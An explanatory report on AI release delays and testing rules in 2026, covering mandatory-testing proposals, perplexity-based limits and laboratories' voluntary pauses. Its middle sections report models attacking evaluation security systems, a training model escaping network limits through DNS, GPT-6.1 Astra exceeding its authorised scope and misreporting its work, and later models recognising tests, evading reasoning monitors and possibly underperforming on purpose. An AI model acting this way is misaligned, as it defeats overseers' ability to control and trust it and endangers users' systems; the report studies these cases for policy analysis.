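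Two more California laws of 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, grew out of bills about who should check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Measures like these can make evaluators more competent and more independent, but licensing an auditor does not shorten the time needed to observe an eight-day agent run.

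### Voluntary access and federal action

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test unreleased models by agreement with the companies. The American body, then under an earlier name, signed its first such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Neither institute can order a company to delay a release until testing is finished.

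The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so a company that signed it can leave if the promised independent auditor asks for more time than the company wants to give.

In June 2026, the American government issued an order that stopped a frontier model, Claude Fable 5. It acted after the model's release and had no testing standard for the model to meet. A government can block a model quickly with such an order, but nobody can plan tests around one.

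The United States still has no federal equivalent of the European code. In June, Amodei welcomed President Donald Trump's executive order as an incremental step towards a larger government role, and at the end of November he was still calling for a law. Trump firmly opposes regulating the industry. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys that Uuk cites from the *Financial Times*. A bill may now be more likely to pass Congress, though Trump could veto it.

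### Amodei's two proposals and the Sanders-Casar bill

Amodei's June essay proposed regulating frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring on the other three dangers sooner. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation authorised and inspected by the government.

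The government could then block a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. His list of elements does not include a minimum testing time.

Under his five principles of 30 November, the risk assessments and the power to block would also cover internal use. The principles include a 60-to-90-day wait, but it applies only to research use, not to the tests.

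| | Must someone test the model before release? | Minimum time for the test | Internal use | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes | 20 business days, as an example | Covered, but by lighter tests | The company; the Commission under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | As the company's own framework provides | None | Company reports on the risks | Nobody under this law |
| Amodei, June | Yes, a third party | None listed | Not listed | The government |
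| Amodei, November | Yes, an agency or licensed body | Fixed wait only for research use | Covered; regulators could block it | Regulators |

A regulator with the power to block releases could still, in effect, require long tests without setting a number of days. If it demanded evidence that takes three months to gather, the company would have to spend that long gathering it. The time would depend on the release, so a minor update might need a week and a new kind of agent half a year. This works only if the regulator is willing to refuse a release and the standard is strict enough to justify refusing. If the standard were a set of questions that a model could answer in an afternoon, the power to block would give testers no extra time.

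A fixed minimum is cruder but harder for a company to negotiate down. An evaluator with a legal right to 20 business days doesn't have to justify the last five. The company might still waste that time by providing a poor checkpoint or too little computing power, so a minimum works best with access rules like those in the European code.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a bill to ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. The ban would make the length of testing irrelevant for the models it covered. Less capable models would still need testing, and someone would have to test a model to decide whether the ban applied to it.

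### Objections to mandatory testing

One objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to supervise it. Large laboratories can afford months of tests more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic is promoting rules that it is well prepared to meet. If companies could choose among licensed private evaluators, they would also have a reason to pick a lenient one. The FAA, Amodei's own analogy, is an example of the risk, since it had left much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees before two of the aircraft crashed.

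Amodei wants the government to inspect private evaluators. A law could go further and have the regulator assign them, paid for by a levy on all laboratories. That would stop a company from dropping an evaluator that asked for another two weeks, though it wouldn't remove the advantage of size.

Opponents also fear that mandatory tests would let China catch up, which is a fairly weak argument against a test as long as the European norm. A 28-day delay before every release wouldn't accumulate from one model to the next, and it is only about a seventh of the lead that ChinaTalk estimates America has. The laboratories could also keep using the models internally during the test. A rule that also blocked internal research, or that lasted for years, would be harder to defend on these grounds.

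The worry that a law would make companies run bad tests is more serious. Amodei shared it in 2023 and 2024, when he thought legislation might impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. He cites Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He changed his mind because he thinks the dangers are now clear, and his main example is Mythos' ability to find security holes.

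That example supports mandatory tests for hacking more than mandatory tests for alignment. Amodei writes only that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". Models also increasingly recognise alignment tests, so a law that named today's tests could soon require companies to produce misleading results.

Samwald and colleagues deal with this by requiring methods that are at least "state of the art" instead of listing particular tests. Signatories must also limit the risk that a model deceives its testers, and show that the results are informative about behaviour outside the test. These requirements can improve as the science does, but a company and a regulator could argue for months over whether a given test met them. A minimum number of days has the advantage of being easy to check without tying testers to any method.

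Others object that testing and slowing down are not enough. If nobody yet knows how to show that a superintelligent system is safe, a regulator has no result to wait for, and it makes no difference whether the wait is 20 days or 90. This is the best argument for a ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose. Amodei accepts part of it, writing that the most powerful systems may, perhaps relatively soon, be more like nuclear weapons material than aircraft, and that governments might then need stronger measures than his. But he doesn't want to write those rules yet, for the same reason he opposed mandatory testing in 2024.

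## What happened when laboratories held models back in 2026?

The delays in the table below were voluntary, unlike Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which the American government forced. OpenAI made the first five in August and September. Amodei described the other three, all at Anthropic, in a 30 November essay.

| What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | Did an alignment test cause it? | What ended it |
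|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | To secure research systems after the Hugging Face attack; Astra might also be Critical in cybersecurity | No | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| OpenAI, August: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To gather evidence of alignment and make the training environment safer | No failed test reported | New safety and security requirements |
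| OpenAI, August to September: GPT-6 Astra's release | Several weeks, then a limited release on 3 September | Critical cybersecurity capability | No, a capability evaluation did | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient but kept advanced cyber functions restricted |
| OpenAI, after 20 September: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet | No, an incident did | Safety and security work |
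| OpenAI, 28 September: GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | Deception and exceeding its authorised scope | Yes | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| Anthropic, from November: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | To protect the model's weights and improve its alignment | No failed test reported | Start planned for January, if Anthropic is satisfied |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November: general release of new frontier models | Open-ended | To get better at detecting misuse | No | Still in force in early December |
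| Anthropic, announced 30 November: full internal deployment of one model | Not reported | Safety and security | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI's August delays overlapped, so their lengths can't be added together. Anthropic had also held back Claude Mythos from February to June, longer than any completed delay in the table.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training and also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It then checked each job before allowing it to resume, and gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems.

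OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to see how models behaved in smaller runs first. This was partly an alignment delay, although OpenAI did not report that a model had failed an alignment test. The company restarted the run on 28 August but wrote four days later that it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests once it thought the model might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days. Only a small group of testers got its advanced cybersecurity functions.

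By then OpenAI had built an alignment test from the July attack. Models were given the hardest tasks from the evaluation that OpenAI's agents had been working on, with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI credited several long-running projects for Astra's better behaviour, so the delay probably explains only part of it. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, however, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects.

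In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days after another escape, IT之家 reports. On 20 September, a model in training had used a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get around its network restrictions. The model's behaviour was an alignment problem, but OpenAI discovered it by monitoring the training run live, not through an alignment test.

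### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. The new model was supposed to handle more complex work with less human help in ChatGPT and the Codex coding agent. On 28 September, shortly before OpenAI's developer conference, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had cancelled the release.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. First, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it could continue a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Second, the model was dishonest about its work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that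 in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

Along with these faults, GPT-6.1 Astra had an improvement that customers would have liked: it was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a job is finished. Jain told the newspaper that it is hard to keep an agent within its permissions and still have it push through obstacles. A user probably wants the agent to look for a file that has moved, but may want it to stop and ask if it lacks permission to open the file. Training that rewards only finished work encourages the agent to treat both obstacles the same way.

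OpenAI planned to investigate what caused the faults and to use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. It would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company therefore seems to have thought it could correct the behaviour in post-training, without the expense of pre-training a new model.

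This is the best evidence from 2026 that alignment tests can stop a commercial release. OpenAI had a more capable product, a planned launch month and an audience of developers about to arrive. Published accounts describe the faults but not how often they occurred, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was slightly or much worse than its predecessor.

The case is weaker evidence for months of testing. OpenAI announced its decision 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. It may have started testing the newer model before that release, but comparing it with the older model on known kinds of misbehaviour was enough to find these faults.

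### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI apparently released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares the model with Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November, so the launch was at least six weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If the launch was in November, it came between 67 and 88 days after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's customers had waited 77 days for GPT-5.6 Sol earlier in the year, so shelving a model did not make the wait unusually long.

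OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the shelved generation, and it kept the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol. The decision of 28 September applied to the larger Astra model, not to Sol.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on one measure of honesty. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than giving a false account of what the model did, however, and OpenAI may have found the new model better overall.

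The comparison is also less reliable than it looks. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. As thezvi argues, if tests become more misleading with each model, an unchanged score means that OpenAI is losing ground. He also suspects that the model held back on some biology tests. OpenAI's own tests found little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements.

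OpenAI acted on some of what it found. After the models proved easier to jailbreak, it changed when they refuse high-risk requests. It also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tightened containment during internal training and testing. A laboratory can reasonably release a model with known faults if other protections make up for them, but the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra had suggested a firmer rule, that a new model must behave at least as well as the last one.

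### Anthropic's delays

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's decision to postpone pre-training its next model was not a response to any incident, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from model training and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

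Much of the work concerned security. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had said in a share-sale filing of 26 October that the training delay was meant to protect its model weights from theft. A month later, Amodei said that alignment was also a purpose.

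The alignment work included improving pre-training data and reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic also began checking whether major changes to its algorithms would make a model harder to monitor, and did so before using those changes in training. This work could prevent faults that testers would otherwise have to find, but it doesn't give them more time with the finished model, because pre-training hasn't started. Anthropic could even shorten the final tests if it later wants to recover the six weeks.

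The pause in general releases could help testers more directly, since the models it covers already exist. Anthropic will lift the pause once it is better at detecting misuse, which could happen before or after the longest alignment tests finish. The delay to full internal deployment is closer in purpose to alignment testing, because a model used throughout the company could act on its own in ways that harm the company's systems or research. The Straits Times reports only that Anthropic delayed this deployment, so it is unclear how much extra testing took place.

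### Google's autumn releases

Google released new models through the same autumn. The last of its four reported Gemini 4 models, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November. Google says Neon ranks first on a coding-agent index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic cites the prospect of recursive self-improvement as a reason to slow down.

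Google may have tested several models at once or as one family, so it would be wrong to infer that the company skipped its tests. Google released all four before Amodei announced Anthropic's pause, so the releases were not a response to it. But they do show that a company could keep releasing models rapidly after OpenAI had shelved one and both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down.

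### What the delays cost

The companies say waiting was expensive. Amodei's essay refers to "costly delays" in launching models both internally and commercially, according to Scripps News. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September stop came "at a real competitive cost". Neither statement includes a figure for lost revenue or customers, and both companies want industry-wide rules, which gives them a reason to stress the cost of acting alone.

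Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. At the rates used earlier, 15 to 29 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is 1.7 to 3.3 points. That is a real loss if a rival continues at full speed, but the estimate measures only lost time and doesn't include lost sales.

According to thezvi, Epoch found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 about level on the index, whereas Anthropic had previously trailed. OpenAI's pauses may have helped Anthropic catch up, but Anthropic was also improving its models unusually quickly and might have closed the gap anyway. OpenAI stopped work several times and discarded a flagship model, but was still at or near the front two months later.

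Share prices are poor evidence of a delay's effect. Anthropic's shares rose by 7% or 8% on the morning of Amodei's essay, but the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic's value had earlier fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion, during a wider fall in AI shares. A single day's usage figures would also be poor evidence, because a rival's launch or a technical fault can change them as easily as a delay can. Several quarters of revenue and customer numbers would be more informative, and Anthropic will have to publish its revenue now that it is listed.

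### Proposals to slow down together

If waiting puts a laboratory at a disadvantage mainly because its rivals don't wait, the laboratories could agree to wait together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. Altman agreed with the general aim, but their companies' promises to admit outside evaluators did not set a common pace for training or releases.

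OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more concrete proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. The limits would depend partly on how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, as measured by perplexity.

OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A lower number means better predictions. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical value of p (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to 40%. A figure of 0.8 would correspond to 45%, and 0.7 to about 50%.

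These small differences have accompanied large changes in what the models can do. OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity at scores below 0.8. Pachocki expects more between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is a good argument for a limit based on prediction, because a laboratory can measure the score during pre-training and stop before it has a finished model with abilities that nobody thought to test.

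But perplexity misses most of what happens in post-training. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress between them. Perplexity also can't distinguish a well-behaved model from a deceptive one built on the same base. If OpenAI repairs GPT-6.1 Astra by post-training alone, the base model's score won't change.

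Laboratories could therefore use a perplexity limit to decide when to stop and gather evidence, but they would still need alignment tests to decide whether to continue. Pachocki thinks current alignment auditing methods will work less well as models become more aware of being tested. He also called for shared norms on how developers test such models and challenge their safety cases before first use. These norms could include a minimum testing time.

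The proposal omits essential details, including what developers must achieve before passing a limit, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters. Pachocki also did not name a first limit or a date. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki accepts this but wrote, in a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*, that laboratories could find comparable measures if they made transparency a goal.

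Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. They complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. They argued that shared standards would keep the more cautious companies from falling behind. Their essay still names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the agreement. OpenAI also calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

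Amodei, whose second essay appeared a few hours earlier, welcomed the perplexity measure but wants a law. He thinks voluntary commitments are not enough because one company that ignores them could endanger the public even if most others comply. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also argues that the largest laboratories would end up writing the rules. A voluntary agreement avoids a powerful regulator, but nobody can make a company stay in it when it wants to launch a model.

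### Delays that outsiders cannot check

Tech Trenches gives a much less generous account of Anthropic's autumn. Nobody outside the company saw the original November training date or will see the training begin. Anthropic chose the delay, decides when its safety work is good enough, and told investors about the delay before presenting it to the public as leadership on safety. Its newest products still came out shortly before its shares began trading. In June, Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. The new delay has no such condition, but the company can end it at any time.

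This is a fair criticism of how little outsiders can verify, but it doesn't show that the delay was invented. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement in a share-sale document carries legal risk. Work that protects a company's secrets can also be useful for safety. METR's employees inside Anthropic could answer part of the question by reporting when pre-training was ready to start, what the company finished during the delay and what it left undone.

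OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to dismiss as publicity, because the company had to admit, days after disclosing other incidents, that its next flagship was more deceptive than the one it was already selling. The announcement may still have helped its reputation for caution, and OpenAI alone set the standard that the model failed.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Uthmeier said that if Altman meant what he had said about slowing down, he could join the request. Such an order would take the decision to resume training away from OpenAI, which none of the company's own pauses did.

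### Can one laboratory wait alone?

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed releases without an agreement that bound their rivals, so competition does not make waiting impossible. But most of these delays lasted weeks, and their purpose was usually to secure the companies' systems or prevent misuse. The longest completed delay, Anthropic's four months with Mythos, came when the company had a lead over its rivals that gave it time to wait.

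A laboratory in third place could not absorb a delay in the same way. Even for a leader, a 90-day test before every release would use up most or all of a few months' lead. No laboratory is known to have accepted that permanent disadvantage for alignment testing. The one release that alignment results stopped in 2026 failed a comparison that took weeks at most to make public, and OpenAI released a replacement soon enough to stay close to its usual schedule.
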